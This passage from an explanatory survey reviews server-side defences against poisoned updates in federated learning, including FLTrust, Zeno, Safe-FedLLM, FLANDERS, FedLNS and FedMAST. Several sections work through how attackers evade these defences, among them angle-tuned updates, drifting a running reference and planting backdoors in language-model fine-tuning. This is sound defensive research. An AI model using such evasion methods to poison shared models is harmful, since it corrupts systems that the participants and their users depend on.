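A server with its own small, clean dataset can train a copy of the shared model on that data each round, as a participant would, and compare each submitted update with the result rather than with other participants' updates. Attackers can't shift this reference by sending more updates or creating fake participants, so in principle the server doesn't need an honest majority. However, the method depends on how well the server's data represent the participants' data.

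### FLTrust

Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, use such a reference to judge the direction of each update. The service provider first collects a clean "root dataset", which in most of their tests had only 100 examples. In each round, the server

1. trains the current shared model on the root dataset, with the same settings as the participants, to get a server update $g_0$,
2. gives each participant's update $g_i$ a trust score, which is its cosine similarity $c_i$ to $g_0$, or zero if the cosine is negative,
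3. rescales each update to the length of $g_0$, and
4. averages the rescaled updates, weighted by their trust scores.

The result of the round is

$$g = \frac{1}{\sum_j \max(0, c_j)} \sum_i \max(0, c_i)\, \frac{\|g_0\|}{\|g_i\|}\, g_i .$$

Take the updates A to E again, with E′ as the subtler alternative to E, and suppose that the server update is (1, 0):

| Update | Trust score | Rescaled to length 1 |
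|---|---|---|
| A (1.0, 0.2) | 0.98 | (0.98, 0.20) |
| B (0.9, 0.1) | 0.99 | (0.99, 0.11) |
| C (1.1, 0.3) | 0.96 | (0.96, 0.26) |
| D (0.8, 0.2) | 0.97 | (0.97, 0.24) |
| E (−3.0, −0.6) | 0 | excluded |
| E′ (0.8, −0.2) | 0.97 | (0.97, −0.24) |

With A to E, the weighted average is about (0.98, 0.20), close to the honest mean of (0.95, 0.20). Replacing E with E′ changes it to (0.98, 0.11), so the second parameter moves little more than half as far as it should. E′ gets the same score as D because the two are mirror images across the server update. The trusted data in this example contain no information about the second parameter, so the server has no basis for scoring one above the other.

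An attacker can exploit this by choosing the angle of its update. An update at an angle $\theta$ to the server update gets a weight of $\cos\theta$, and after rescaling, its component perpendicular to the server update is $\sin\theta$ times the server update's length. The weighted component is therefore $\tfrac{1}{2}\sin 2\theta$ times that length, which is largest at 45 degrees. If an attacker sends (0.71, −0.71) in place of E, the second parameter moves by only 0.06, and with two such attackers it moves the wrong way. FLTrust limits each attacker's influence, but the effects of many attackers still add up.

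Cao and colleagues tested FLTrust on five image datasets and one of movement data from smartphones, usually with 100 participants, of whom 20 per cent were malicious. On CIFAR-10, the shared model made the following percentages of errors. The "trim" attack is designed to defeat the trimmed mean and the median, and the last column adds the success rate of an amplified backdoor:

| Method | No attack | Trim attack | Backdoor: errors / success |
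|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 16 | 81 | 90 / 100 |
| Krum | 54 | 51 | 44 / 7 |
| Trimmed mean | 24 | 72 | 22 / 96 |
| Median | 25 | 75 | 25 / 96 |
| FLTrust | 18 | 20 | 18 / 2 |

They also designed an attack against FLTrust itself, in which the attackers knew the server update and every honest update. The attack raised the error rate on CIFAR-10 only to 20 per cent. Across the six datasets, FLTrust stayed about as accurate as plain averaging without an attack until the share of malicious clients reached between 40 and a little over 60 per cent. They also report that FLTrust tolerated up to 90 per cent on MNIST with uneven data.

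Further tests on MNIST measured what each part of FLTrust contributed. Training on the 100 trusted examples alone gave an error rate of 21 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for FLTrust, so the model still learned mostly from the participants' updates. Without the cut-off at zero, the error rate was 28 per cent even with no attack, and about 90 per cent under attack. Without rescaling, the amplified backdoor raised the error rate to 94 per cent. The attack designed against FLTrust also raised it to 94 per cent when the server update was counted alongside the participants' updates with a trust score of 1.

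These are strong results, but the conditions were favourable. Every participant took part in every round and made only one training step before reporting, which allows almost no client drift. The attack designed against FLTrust was meant to raise the overall error rate, not to plant a backdoor. Cao and colleagues also prove a bound on the damage for any number of attackers, but the proof assumes a bowl-shaped loss function, which neural networks don't have, and trusted data from the same distribution as the participants' data. The main error term grows with $\sqrt{d/|D_0|}$, where $d$ is the number of parameters and $|D_0|$ the number of trusted examples. For a million parameters and 100 examples this factor is 100, so the bound provides little assurance for networks of ordinary size.

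### Scoring by validation loss

The server can also apply an update and check whether the model gets better. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018), in *Zeno*, measure this by the loss, a number that is high when the model predicts badly, on a few trusted examples. If $w$ is the current model and $L$ the loss on those examples, an update $\Delta$ gets the score

$$L(w) - L(w + \Delta) - \rho\,\|\Delta\|^2 .$$

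The last term, with a small constant $\rho$, penalises long updates. The server ranks all updates by score, discards the lowest $b$ and averages the rest. Malicious participants may be in the majority, but $b$ must be at least their number, so the server needs an upper limit on how many there are.

For short updates, the drop in loss is roughly the inner product of the update with the direction in which the loss falls fastest. If that direction is again (1, 0), with a slope of 1, A to D lower the loss by 1.0, 0.9, 1.1 and 0.8, and E raises it by 3.0. E′ and D both lower it by 0.8 and are equally long, so they get the same score. Measuring the loss instead of the direction therefore doesn't make up for information missing from the trusted data.

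Xie and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 model on 20 machines, of which 8 or 12 were faulty. The faulty machines either trained on wrong labels or reversed the signs of their gradients. When 12 reversed their signs, Zeno was the only method tested that kept training from collapsing. It used four trusted examples in each round, though one was enough. In most of these tests, all machines drew on the same data. When the machines had different data, Zeno still made reasonable progress, but the server had access to the entire dataset, which federated learning is supposed to prevent.

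Ranking is impossible in asynchronous training, where the server applies each update as soon as it arrives. For this case, Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019), in *Zeno++*, use a fixed threshold. They rescale each incoming gradient $g$ to the length of the server's own validation gradient $v$, and replace the loss calculation with the inner product. Their test then reduces to a limit on the cosine,

$$\cos(g, v) \ge \frac{\rho}{\gamma} - \frac{\epsilon}{\|v\|^2} ,$$

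where $\gamma$ is the learning rate and $\epsilon$ a tolerance. With their settings ($\gamma = 0.1$, $\rho = 0.002$, $\epsilon = 0.1$), the limit is −0.08 when $v$ has a length of 1. If $v$ is shorter than about 0.31, the limit falls below −1 and the server accepts everything, including gradients that point exactly the wrong way. The rescaling keeps those gradients short, but a long run of them could still do harm.

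In tests with ten machines, of which four or eight were malicious, Zeno++ filtered out most of the harmful gradients but also about half of the honest ones, which would be hard to justify to a group of ten hospitals. It may have rejected so many honest gradients because of noise. When noise dominates two gradients, their cosine is close to zero and is negative about as often as positive, so a limit near zero rejects many honest gradients. Kardam, an earlier filter that Xie and colleagues used for comparison, caught every malicious gradient but rejected nearly 99 per cent of the honest ones, which made it worse than training on the server's validation data alone.

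Khan and colleagues describe another variant, loss-based rejection, in which the server computes the loss with and without each update and removes the updates that increase it. Cao and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which this kind of filtering failed in many cases. Gauntlet, a system for training language models over the internet, also scores contributions by their effect on the loss.

### A reference model and an auditor

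Two models can perform equally well on a validation set and still process the inputs differently. *Using Anomaly Detection to Detect Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning Applications* (Raza, Li and colleagues, 2022) therefore compares the models' internal activations, the intermediate values that a network computes on the way to its answer. This approach is based on the observation that networks of the same design, trained on similar data, develop similar activations.

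The server trains a reference model on one part of a public dataset. It runs that data through the model and records each input, the activations of the last convolutional layer, and the probability the model assigns to the correct class. The server uses these records to train an *auditor*, a one-class support vector machine that learns a boundary around a single group of normal examples and classifies anything outside it as abnormal. To check a participant, the server loads the submitted parameters into the reference model, runs the other part of the public data through it, and computes the percentage of the resulting records that the auditor classifies as abnormal.

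Even an honest model produces some abnormal records. The server therefore compares the percentage with a threshold,

$$P = h_{\text{test}} + \alpha\,|h_{\text{test}} - h_{\text{train}}| ,$$

where $h_{\text{train}}$ and $h_{\text{test}}$ are the reference model's own percentages on the two parts of the public data, and $\alpha$ sets the tolerance. With $\alpha = 1$, a classifier of human activities had $h_{\text{test}} = 20$ and a difference of 10, so the threshold was 30 per cent. Honest participants scored between 10 and 24 per cent and malicious ones between 81 and 100. For a classifier of heart recordings, the threshold was 25 per cent. One honest participant reached 22 per cent, and an attacker who had swapped the labels of two classes scored 48.

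The server excluded every malicious update in these tests and no honest ones, but there were only three participants, two of them honest. Although Raza and colleagues assume that attackers know the whole framework, the attacks they tested were not designed to evade it. They acknowledge that a small amount of poisoning would stay below the threshold and that many colluding attackers could then do damage. Their shared model reached its best accuracy after one round. In a longer training run, honest models from early rounds would probably differ from a fully trained reference, and the auditor might flag them all.

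### Detectors that learn from labelled updates

If the server has examples of malicious updates in advance, it can train a classifier to recognise them. *Safe-FedLLM* (Tao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) does this for the joint fine-tuning of language models. Participants use LoRA, which leaves the original model unchanged and trains small additional matrices, so each participant sends far fewer numbers than the full model contains. Before training starts, the server collects labelled examples of good and bad LoRA updates. It uses them to train a *probe*, a logistic regression that takes the changes in one set of matrices in the model's first layer and returns the probability that an update is malicious.

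The probe stays fixed during training, and Tao and colleagues use its output in three ways. The *step-level* defence classifies the update after every local training step and keeps running counts of benign and malicious results for each participant, gradually discounting older results. The participant's weight is $\alpha/(\alpha + \beta)$, where $\alpha$ is the benign count and $\beta$ the malicious count. The *client-level* defence classifies only the final update of each round and averages the results over rounds. In the *shadow-level* defence, each participant trains a second set of LoRA matrices used only for inspection. If the probe classifies a share $r$ of the shadow's steps as malicious, the participant's weight is $(1 - r)^\eta$, where $\eta$ sets the severity of the penalty. If the average weight in a round is too low, the server skips the round.

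In one experiment, 70 per cent of participants fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on ordinary chat data and the other 30 per cent on harmful material. Tao and colleagues measured safety with a pattern-matching test, on which a higher score means a safer model. The score was 91 without attackers and 52 when the server simply averaged all participants' updates. It was 60 with Multi-Krum, 53 with FLAME, and between 84 and 92 with the three versions of the probe. On a second chat dataset, the score was 79 to 82 with the probe, compared with 85 without attackers and 49 with plain averaging. The step-level version made the model less useful on that dataset, where its answers scored 3.0 for quality instead of 4.0.

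This advantage over general-purpose methods is large, but the test was easier than real use would be. The honest updates came from two collections of chat conversations and the malicious ones from datasets of harmful content, so the probe may partly have learned to distinguish sources of text. An honest participant with unusual text, such as a poison-control centre, might then look malicious. The shadow-level defence also relies on participants to train the shadow properly. An attacker who controls the software could train the shadow on harmless conversations and send a poisoned update alongside it.

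Tao and colleagues found that the probe becomes less reliable in later rounds, because updates change as the learning rate falls and the shared model moves away from its starting point. For the step-level and client-level defences, they therefore freeze each participant's weight after a set number of rounds. A participant who behaves well until then could attack afterwards without losing any weight.

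### When the trusted data do not match

Cao and colleagues measured what happens to FLTrust when the trusted set is unbalanced. They drew an increasing share of its 100 examples from a single class. With ten classes, 10 per cent is the balanced case. The table gives the percentage of errors with no attack and under the attack designed against FLTrust:

| Share from one class | CIFAR-10: none / attack | Uneven MNIST: none / attack |
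|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18 / 20 | 5 / 6 |
| 40% | 18 / 27 | 6 / 8 |
| 60% | 21 / 68 | 8 / 13 |
| 80% | 90 / 90 | 11 / 90 |

A moderate imbalance does little harm. At 60 per cent, the CIFAR-10 model still performs normally without an attack, so an operator could overlook the problem until an attack begins. At 80 per cent, the model has a 90 per cent error rate even without an attack, which is no better than guessing among ten classes.

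Participants with rare data can lose their influence even when the trusted set matches the overall mix. Suppose a hospital specialises in a rare disease and honestly sends (−0.1, 1.0). Its cosine with the server update (1, 0) is −0.10, so FLTrust gives it no weight, just as it gave E none. If it sends (0.2, 1.0), its trust score is 0.20, about a fifth of what A to D receive. If all the trusted records come from adults, the server may give little weight to children's hospitals even when they are the majority. The server is therefore most likely to discount the participants whose data would best fill the gaps in the trusted set.

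Collecting more trusted data is the obvious answer but can be expensive. *GuardFed* (Li, Zhou et al., 2025) proposes enlarging a small clean set with synthetic examples and training the reference model on the result. SD-CSFL, another defence, uses synthetic data to calibrate its threshold. Synthetic examples can make a reference less noisy, but a generator that learns only from the small set has no information about the diseases or dialects missing from it, so the enlarged set may have the same gaps.

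GuardFed also checks whether a model treats groups equally, which overall accuracy can hide. Li and colleagues consider attackers who flip a sensitive attribute in their data, for example recording women as men, while they or their accomplices add noise to the updates. The server scores each update by its distance from the reference model and by how equally the resulting model treats the groups, and it averages only the updates that score above a threshold. One measure of equal treatment is the difference between groups in the rate of positive predictions. If a model approves 60 per cent of men and 40 per cent of women, the difference is 0.2. Li and colleagues report that GuardFed preserved both accuracy and fairness where existing defences, and combinations of them, failed. The server can compute such a measure only if it has trusted records that state each person's group correctly.

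### Why a backdoor can pass a clean test

Because a backdoor acts only on inputs with the attacker's trigger, the loss on a trusted set without such inputs can stay the same or even improve. In Cao and colleagues' tests of older methods, the backdoor worked on 96 per cent of the target pictures in CIFAR-10 under the trimmed mean, while the error rate on ordinary pictures was 22 per cent, compared with 24 per cent without an attack. With plain averaging on unevenly distributed MNIST data, the backdoor worked every time and the error rate fell from 4 to 2 per cent. Cao and colleagues suspect that the attackers' additional training examples helped the model to generalise.

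Some backdoors use natural features, such as a green car, instead of an artificial trigger, so a trusted set might contain them by chance. But if one picture in 1,000 shows a green car, a random set of 100 has a 90 per cent chance of containing none. Even if a larger set contained a few green cars, misclassifying them would change the average loss only slightly.

Internal activations have the same limitation. A backdoored model may process clean inputs almost exactly as an honest one does, which leaves an auditor that sees only clean inputs with little evidence of the backdoor. FLTrust did hold the backdoor's success rate to 2 per cent on CIFAR-10, but that attack relied on multiplying the update by the number of participants, and FLTrust's rescaling cancels the multiplication. It is less clear how well FLTrust would work against many attackers who each add a small backdoor component to an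 otherwise useful update.

### Choosing and protecting the trusted set

Trusted data can come from several sources. Cao and colleagues mention that Google had employees type on its keyboard to create such a set, and they suggest hiring people to label images. For Zeno++, Xie and colleagues propose using data from a trusted third party or from a group of trusted participants who add noise to protect privacy. Raza and colleagues prefer public datasets that a scientific community maintains. However, employees may not write like the general public, noise makes the reference less precise, and attackers can also download a public dataset.

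Raza and colleagues point out that an attacker who has the trusted examples can train a model on them so that it scores well on the test. With FLTrust, such an attacker can also estimate the server update, because every participant receives the current shared model. FLTrust remained robust when Cao and colleagues gave their attackers exact knowledge of that update, but a loss test on a handful of known examples is probably easier to fool. In Zeno, the server draws its examples only after the updates have arrived, so attackers may know what kind of data to expect but not which examples the server will use. This protection requires a pool of examples too large for an attacker to train on all of it.

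Poisoned trusted data are more dangerous than leaked data. If an insider corrupted the set so badly that the server update became (−1, 0), FLTrust would give E a trust score of 0.98 and exclude A to D. The round would then move the model in E's direction alone, (−0.98, −0.20), whereas a plain average of all five updates would still move it slightly the right way. Cao and colleagues accept that FLTrust may fail if someone poisons the root dataset, and recommend that the provider collect and label it by hand instead of taking it from the internet. With only 100 examples, two people can check every label independently. Cao and colleagues also suggest dividing the set into parts with different levels of trust, so that the most carefully checked examples count for more.

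The trusted set should resemble the participants' data in its mix of classes and deliberately include rare groups, because a random sample of 100 has a 37 per cent chance of missing a group that makes up 1 per cent of the population. An operator who knows that some participants are honest can test the detector on their updates before relying on it. If a specialist clinic among them gets almost no weight, the trusted set probably lacks the kind of patient the clinic treats.

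The trusted set also needs updating as the data clients train on changes. Raza and colleagues warn that their method is unsuitable where new classes keep appearing, as with rapidly changing viruses or new kinds of network intrusion, unless the public data can be updated quickly enough. They suggest adding new examples once experts have validated them and removing any that turn out to be malicious. FLTrust computes a new server update every round, so it uses new examples from the next round onwards. With an auditor or a probe, the server also has to retrain the detector and measure again how honest updates score, since the old threshold may no longer fit.

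## Scoring an update against earlier rounds

Without trusted data, a server can still use the updates it received in earlier rounds. An honest participant trains on much the same data each time, and the shared model usually changes little between rounds, so the participant's next update is partly predictable. The server can forecast that update and compare the forecast with the update it receives. If six of ten hospitals turn malicious in the same round, their updates determine the median and form the largest cluster, but the server can still compare each hospital's update with a forecast based on that hospital's honest past.

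Forecasting a participant's updates works best against attackers who send erratic updates, or who behaved honestly for a while before they attacked. It is less useful against a participant that has trained on mislabelled data since the first round. That participant runs the standard program on a fixed dataset, so its updates should be about as predictable as an honest participant's.

### Forecasts for each participant

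FLDetector, which Zhang, Cao and two co-authors presented in 2022, forecasts the gradient that each participant will send. The forecast depends on *curvature*, the rate at which a gradient changes as the model's parameters change. If participant $i$ sent the gradient $g_i^{t-1}$ in the last round, and the shared model has since moved from $w_{t-1}$ to $w_t$, the forecast is

$$\hat g_i^{\,t} = g_i^{t-1} + H\,(w_t - w_{t-1}) ,$$

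where $H$ is the server's estimate of the curvature. The server

1. estimates $H$ from how the combined gradient changed with the model in recent rounds,
2. measures the distance between each participant's forecast and the gradient it sent,
3. averages these distances over several rounds to get a suspicion score, and
4. clusters the scores and, if there is more than one cluster, flags the participants in the higher one.

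For example, suppose a model's only parameter has just fallen by 0.5 and the estimated curvature $H$ is 1.2. The server expects a participant whose last gradient was 2.0 to send 2.0 − 1.2 × 0.5 = 1.4, and one whose last gradient was 0.5 to send −0.1. The two gradients differ widely, but neither participant looks suspicious if it sends roughly what the server forecast for it. However, the server uses the same $H$ for everyone. If the second participant's data give a curvature of 2.0, its honest update will be 0.5 − 2.0 × 0.5 = −0.5, which is 0.4 from the forecast. These errors grow as the participants' data become more different.

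Gabrielli, Belli and colleagues (2023), in *Protecting Federated Learning from Extreme Model Poisoning Attacks*, tested FLDetector on unevenly distributed image data with 100 participants. When 20 per cent of them were malicious, FLDetector's precision was between 18 and 22 per cent, about what random selection would achieve. This test was hard for FLDetector because a new random set of participants attacked in each round, and averaging over rounds helps only if the same ones attack repeatedly. But *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) also reports that FLDetector often failed to identify attackers, and attributes this to differences between participants' data. *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025) reports that existing detectors often flag honest participants, especially when targeted and untargeted attacks occur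 together. All three papers propose rival methods, so their authors had an interest in finding weaknesses.

The rival from Gabrielli and colleagues, FLANDERS, forecasts all participants' models together. Let $\Theta_t$ be a matrix with one column for each participant, containing the parameters of the model it submitted in round $t$. The forecast is

$$\hat\Theta_t = A\,\Theta_{t-1}\,B .$$

The matrix $A$ combines parameters and $B$ combines participants, so the forecast for one participant can use what the others sent. The server fits both matrices to recent rounds, with a window of two in the experiments. Each participant's anomaly score is the squared distance between its column and the forecast. The server keeps the $k$ models with the lowest scores and passes them to an ordinary or robust averaging rule.

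Suppose three participants last submitted 1.0, 1.2 and 0.9 for a single parameter, and the fitted rule multiplies every value by 0.95. The forecasts are 0.95, 1.14 and about 0.86. If the participants now submit 0.96, 1.13 and 1.60, the first two score 0.0001 each and the third scores about 0.55.

The time needed to fit $A$ grows with the cube of the number of parameters, so the server samples only 500 of them. If an attack changed only ten parameters in a model with a million, the sample would have a 0.5 per cent chance of including any of the ten. This matters little for the untargeted attacks that Gabrielli and colleagues consider, which change many parameters, but a backdoor that changes only a few could easily escape detection.

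An experiment on MNIST followed one honest and one malicious participant through 50 rounds to test whether honest models are more predictable. It measured how much information each submitted model contained about the next. The honest participant's models contained more of this information under all four attacks. The difference was statistically clear each time, though weakest for "A Little is Enough", whose updates stay close to honest ones. However, one participant of each kind is a small sample.

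In the main tests, 100 participants took part in each of the 50 rounds. When 80 were malicious, FLANDERS flagged all the attackers and no honest participants on four image datasets. Filtering updates this way before plain averaging raised accuracy on MNIST from between 11 and 21 per cent to between 75 and 84. When 20 were malicious, FLANDERS was again perfect against three of the four attacks. Against the fourth, which searches for the update that shifts the average most, its precision was only 13 per cent on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and 58 per cent on CIFAR-10. Choosing at random would have given 20 per cent, so on the first two datasets the malicious models were closer to their forecasts than most honest ones.

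These results probably overstate how well FLANDERS would work in practice. Precision always equals recall, which implies that the server removed exactly as many participants as were malicious. It therefore seems to have set $k$ using the true number of attackers, although Gabrielli and colleagues say the method doesn't require that number. If the server expected 80 attackers and kept only 20 models, but there were actually 20 attackers, it would remove at least 60 honest participants and its precision couldn't exceed 25 per cent. FLANDERS also benefited because the attackers were chosen at random each round. At the 20 per cent level, about four in five malicious updates came from participants that had been honest one round earlier, so their models changed abruptly.

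An attacker who knows the method can also submit the forecast itself. In a test with 20 participants, five of them malicious, the attackers ran the same forecasting model on their own submissions and sent its output, a worse model than honest training produces. When they had to guess which parameters the server sampled, FLANDERS with Multi-Krum was still at least as accurate as any alternative tested. When they knew which parameters it sampled, adding FLANDERS to plain averaging lowered accuracy from 78 to 65 per cent on MNIST and from 25 to 10 per cent on CIFAR-10. Gabrielli and colleagues suspect that the filter removed honest models and kept the malicious ones.

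### A record of the whole group

A server can compare each participant's update with a record of what the whole group has sent in earlier rounds, rather than with a forecast of that update. *FedLNS* (Li, Park and colleagues, 2026) does this for language models using only the normalization layers. These layers rescale, and in some designs shift, the values inside the model, and they contain a small share of its parameters. The server records how each participant's training changed these layers, which Li and colleagues call the participant's *signature*, and keeps the latest signature from every participant it has seen.

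For each parameter, the server computes the median of the stored changes and their median absolute deviation (MAD), the median distance from that median. If the median change is 0.02 and the MAD is 0.005, a change of 0.05 is (0.05 − 0.02)/0.005 = 6 MADs away. A participant's score is the median size of these deviations across parameters. The server then tests whether the current participants fit better as one group or two. If one group fits better, it keeps everyone. Otherwise, it keeps the group with the lower median score.

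The stored signatures make attackers less likely to control the reference. In the experiments, 200 participants trained together, 20 per round. If 80 of the 200 are malicious, they make up at least half of a random round about 23 per cent of the time. A random set of 100 stored signatures is at least half malicious only about 0.3 per cent of the time. The general bound that Li and colleagues prove is quite loose, giving 13 per cent for this case. Attackers can still outnumber honest participants in a round, but the median of the stored signatures will usually stay within the range of honest values.

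Li and colleagues trained three kinds of language model from scratch while 40 per cent of participants learned to predict random words. They measured *perplexity*, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between, so lower is better. A GPT-style model reached 1,282 with FedLNS and 1,450 with the best of six other methods. With uneven data, the figures were 1,287 and 1,580. The other two kinds of model improved less, by between 4 and 10 per cent. A perplexity above 1,000 is poor, and the GPT-style model reached 1,247 with FedLNS even without an attack. The tests did not include attackers who imitate honest signatures or participants who change their identity.

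*Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* (Subramanian, Khan and Islam, 2026) presents FedMAST, which compares updates both within a round and over time. The server computes 22 features of each update, such as its length, its direction and the share of its length in the last layer. It then scores how unusual the features are in the current round, how unusual certain pairs of features are together, and how far the features depart from a record of accepted updates. The server normally rejects an update that exceeds the limit on at least two of the three scores.

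A separate score measures whether each participant repeatedly shifts the internal structure of the model's layers in the same direction. It uses a running average that keeps 0.7 of its old value each round. If the noise is independent from round to round, averaging reduces it to about 42 per cent of its original size but leaves a constant shift unchanged, so the score can reveal an attack that looks normal in any single round.

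The running average mattered most for a backdoor attack that aligns each layer of the malicious update with the directions of honest updates. In CIFAR-10 tests with 100 participants, ten per round, each of the first three scores flagged less than 2 per cent of the malicious updates, while the running average flagged 89 per cent. When Subramanian and colleagues switched off the running average, FedMAST's recall fell from 99.7 to 30 per cent and the backdoor's success rate rose from 1 to 24 per cent. Removing the historical record instead reduced recall to 67 per cent.

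Across six attacks, backdoors succeeded less than 3 per cent of the time in the last 100 of 200 rounds, but FedMAST rejected between 4 and 24 per cent of honest updates. Five groups of data accounted for a third of the false rejections but only 6.5 per cent of appearances by honest participants, and the server rejected 69 per cent of their updates. In one closer test of such participants, their mix of labels was ordinary, so an operator could not have identified them from that alone.

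### Loss reported by participants

In *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection*, Bhaskar, Minimol and Binu (2026) propose FL-LTD, a method in which the server monitors each participant's reported training loss instead of analysing its updates. The server computes the relative change in loss between successive rounds, $|\ell_t - \ell_{t-1}|/\ell_{t-1}$, where $\ell_t$ is the loss reported in round $t$. A very large change may indicate poisoning, and almost no change while the loss is still high may indicate free riding. The server reduces a flagged participant's weight for a fixed number of rounds, then restores its full weight if no new anomaly appears.

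Bhaskar and colleagues tested this on MNIST with five participants, one of whom falsified its loss. After 20 rounds, accuracy was 84 per cent with FL-LTD and 41 per cent with plain averaging. It's unclear what caused the drop to 41 per cent, because plain averaging doesn't use the reported loss. The attacker presumably sent harmful updates as well, but the paper describes only the false loss.

The more basic problem is that each participant reports its own loss, and the server would need its own data to check it. An attacker could report losses of 2.0, 1.8, 1.62 and so on, falling 10 per cent a round, while sending any update it likes. Loss trends may help the server notice a broken device or a careless free rider, but they don't protect against an attacker who knows the server is monitoring them.

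### How attackers shift a running average

Attackers can also corrupt a record that the server keeps itself, because they contribute to it. A running average is the simplest example. (The developers of SENTINEL, a detector for training language models over the internet, compared one with an average from the same round.) Suppose the server tracks one property of the updates. Its reference is $b_t$, the average value submitted in round $t$ is $\bar x_t$, and the server updates the reference by

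$$b_{t+1} = 0.9\,b_t + 0.1\,\bar x_t .$$

A fifth of participants are malicious and always submit $b_t + 0.5$, which is just inside the alarm limit. If the honest values stay at 1.0, the average submission is $0.8 \times 1.0 + 0.2\,(b_t + 0.5) = 0.9 + 0.2\,b_t$, and so

$$b_{t+1} = 0.92\,b_t + 0.09 .$$

The reference rises from 1.0 to 1.01, then 1.019, and settles at 0.09/0.08 = 1.125. By then the attackers are submitting 1.625, so they have gained an extra 0.125 without ever being more than 0.5 from the reference. The honest values prevent any further rise.

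This anchor disappears if honest participants follow the shared model. They start each round from a model that the attackers have already shifted, so their submissions may also shift in properties such as parameter size. If honest participants always submit $b_t$, the average submission is $b_t + 0.1$, and the reference climbs by 0.01 per round without limit. After 100 rounds it has doubled from 1.0 to 2.0, but the attackers are still only 0.5 away from it. In practice, honest training will probably pull the model part of the way back. If honest values follow half of the shift, the reference settles at 1.25, and if they follow nine-tenths of it, at 2.25.

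A longer memory slows this process but doesn't stop it. The table compares three running averages, assuming independent noise from round to round and, in the last column, honest participants who follow the reference completely:

| Share of old value kept | Noise that remains | Rounds to absorb half of a real change | Climb per round under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 58% | 1 | 0.05 |
| 0.9 | 23% | 7 | 0.01 |
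| 0.99 | 7% | 69 | 0.001 |

If honest values stay at 1.0, the reference eventually reaches 1.125 whatever share the server keeps. Keeping 0.99 instead of 0.9 only makes this take about ten times as long, which might be enough if training ends before then. But the reference would also lag far behind real changes in the data.

The server can use each round's median instead of its mean. If all honest values are 1.0, attackers who make up a fifth of participants can't move the median. If honest values vary with a standard deviation of 0.1, attackers who all submit high values raise the median by about 0.03. When honest participants follow the reference, the reference climbs by about 0.003 per round, which is a third of the earlier rate but still has no limit.

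### Starting the record

A detector needs some history before it can compare updates, and an attacker may be present from the first round. FLANDERS uses a robust rule such as the trimmed mean in that round, because plain averaging could let malicious models into both the shared model and the history. FedLNS leaves the shared model unchanged until the server has signatures from 100 of the 200 participants, which takes about seven rounds with 20 participants per round.

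A longer wait gives a better reference at first. Li and colleagues compared starting screening immediately with waiting for 150 participants, which takes about 14 rounds. Over the first ten rounds after screening began, waiting reduced perplexity by 11 per cent for the GPT-style model, 32 per cent for the BERT-style model and 75 per cent for the LLaMA-style model. During the wait, participants train for several rounds without improving the shared model. If some participants rarely connect, the server may never receive updates from all of them, so it has to start screening with an incomplete record.

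FedMAST can begin with a record from 50 attack-free rounds, as it did in Subramanian and colleagues' main tests. This is the safest start, but somebody has to guarantee that no attacks occurred in those rounds. A group of hospitals might do so by supervising a pilot run, but a service open to strangers would find this difficult. Without such a record, FedMAST uses a two-round warm-up. When one participant attacked from the first round, the server accepted its updates in both warm-up rounds, and the backdoor succeeded about 20 per cent of the time. The server then rejected all 98 later malicious updates. This is encouraging, but the test used only one kind of attack, and a larger group of attackers could distort a two-round record much more than a single attacker could.

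### Frozen and rolling histories

Once training is under way, the server can freeze the record or keep adding to it. Later attackers can't contaminate a frozen record, but it gradually goes out of date. Suppose honest updates averaged 1.0 in length, with a standard deviation of 0.1, when the server froze the record. If the learning rate later halves, honest updates will be about half as long, or five standard deviations below the recorded average. Angles and ratios, such as the share of an update's length in the last layer, probably change less. FedMAST's record uses many such features, which may be one reason a frozen record of 50 rounds remained useful for 200 rounds as the learning rate fell.

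A rolling record keeps up with such changes, but the server has to select which updates to add. FedMAST's rolling record covers the last 20 admitted rounds. It includes updates only from rounds the server classifies as reliable, and only those whose suspicion score is no higher than the round's median. In a suspicious round, the server combines the accepted updates by taking their median and does not update the record.

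This protects the record, but an attacker who makes most rounds look suspicious can stop the server from refreshing it. In the main tests, the server classified only 19 per cent of rounds as reliable under one attack, 2 per cent under another and none under a third attack. At 19 per cent, replacing a 20-round record would take about 105 rounds, so the record would be almost as out of date as a frozen one.

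Excluding flagged updates can also make the record too narrow. Suppose honest values are normally distributed and the server excludes everything more than two standard deviations from the mean. The standard deviation of the remaining values is 12 per cent smaller. If the server then sets its limit at two of these smaller standard deviations, it flags 7.8 per cent of honest updates instead of 4.6, and each repetition narrows the range further. FedMAST adds only the less suspicious half of each round's updates to its record, so the record should also understate normal variation. It partly compensates by comparing each participant's distance from the record with the distances of the others in the same round.

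FedLNS instead stores every signature, even from participants it has just flagged. This avoids narrowing the record and lets it follow real changes, but leaves the median as the main protection against contamination. Some signatures also become old. If a tenth of participants take part in each round, about 35 per cent will have missed the last ten rounds, so their signatures may come from a stage of training when typical updates were different.

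When FLANDERS flags a participant, it replaces that participant's model in the record with the one from the previous round or with the current shared model. Without this substitution, if a participant sent two similar malicious models in a row, the second would match the forecast. An attacker that returned to honest training would also look anomalous, because the server would be comparing its new model with its earlier malicious ones.

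### New and rare participants

A server has no past updates from a newcomer. FLANDERS also treats participants absent from the previous round as new. The server scores new participants by their distance from the current shared model instead of from a forecast, then ranks these scores together with the forecast errors of regular participants, although the two are not obviously comparable. An honest newcomer with a lot of data may move far from the shared model and so score worse than a regular participant, even though the server has no evidence that it behaved unusually.

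Phones rarely take part twice, so almost every phone in a round is new. Gabrielli and colleagues acknowledge that FLANDERS loses its advantage over simpler methods in this setting, and they recommend it for training with tens to hundreds of participants.

FedMAST can score a newcomer against its record of the whole group, but its individual score for each participant requires at least five appearances. With ten of 100 participants in each round, reaching five takes 50 rounds on average. An attacker who can change identity after four appearances would never receive an individual score. Both FedMAST and FedLNS therefore assume that participants keep the same identifiers, which is easier to ensure with hospitals than with phones. Delaying or reducing a newcomer's influence would limit the damage from changed identities, but it would also penalise honest participants who connect only occasionally.

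### Real changes in honest updates

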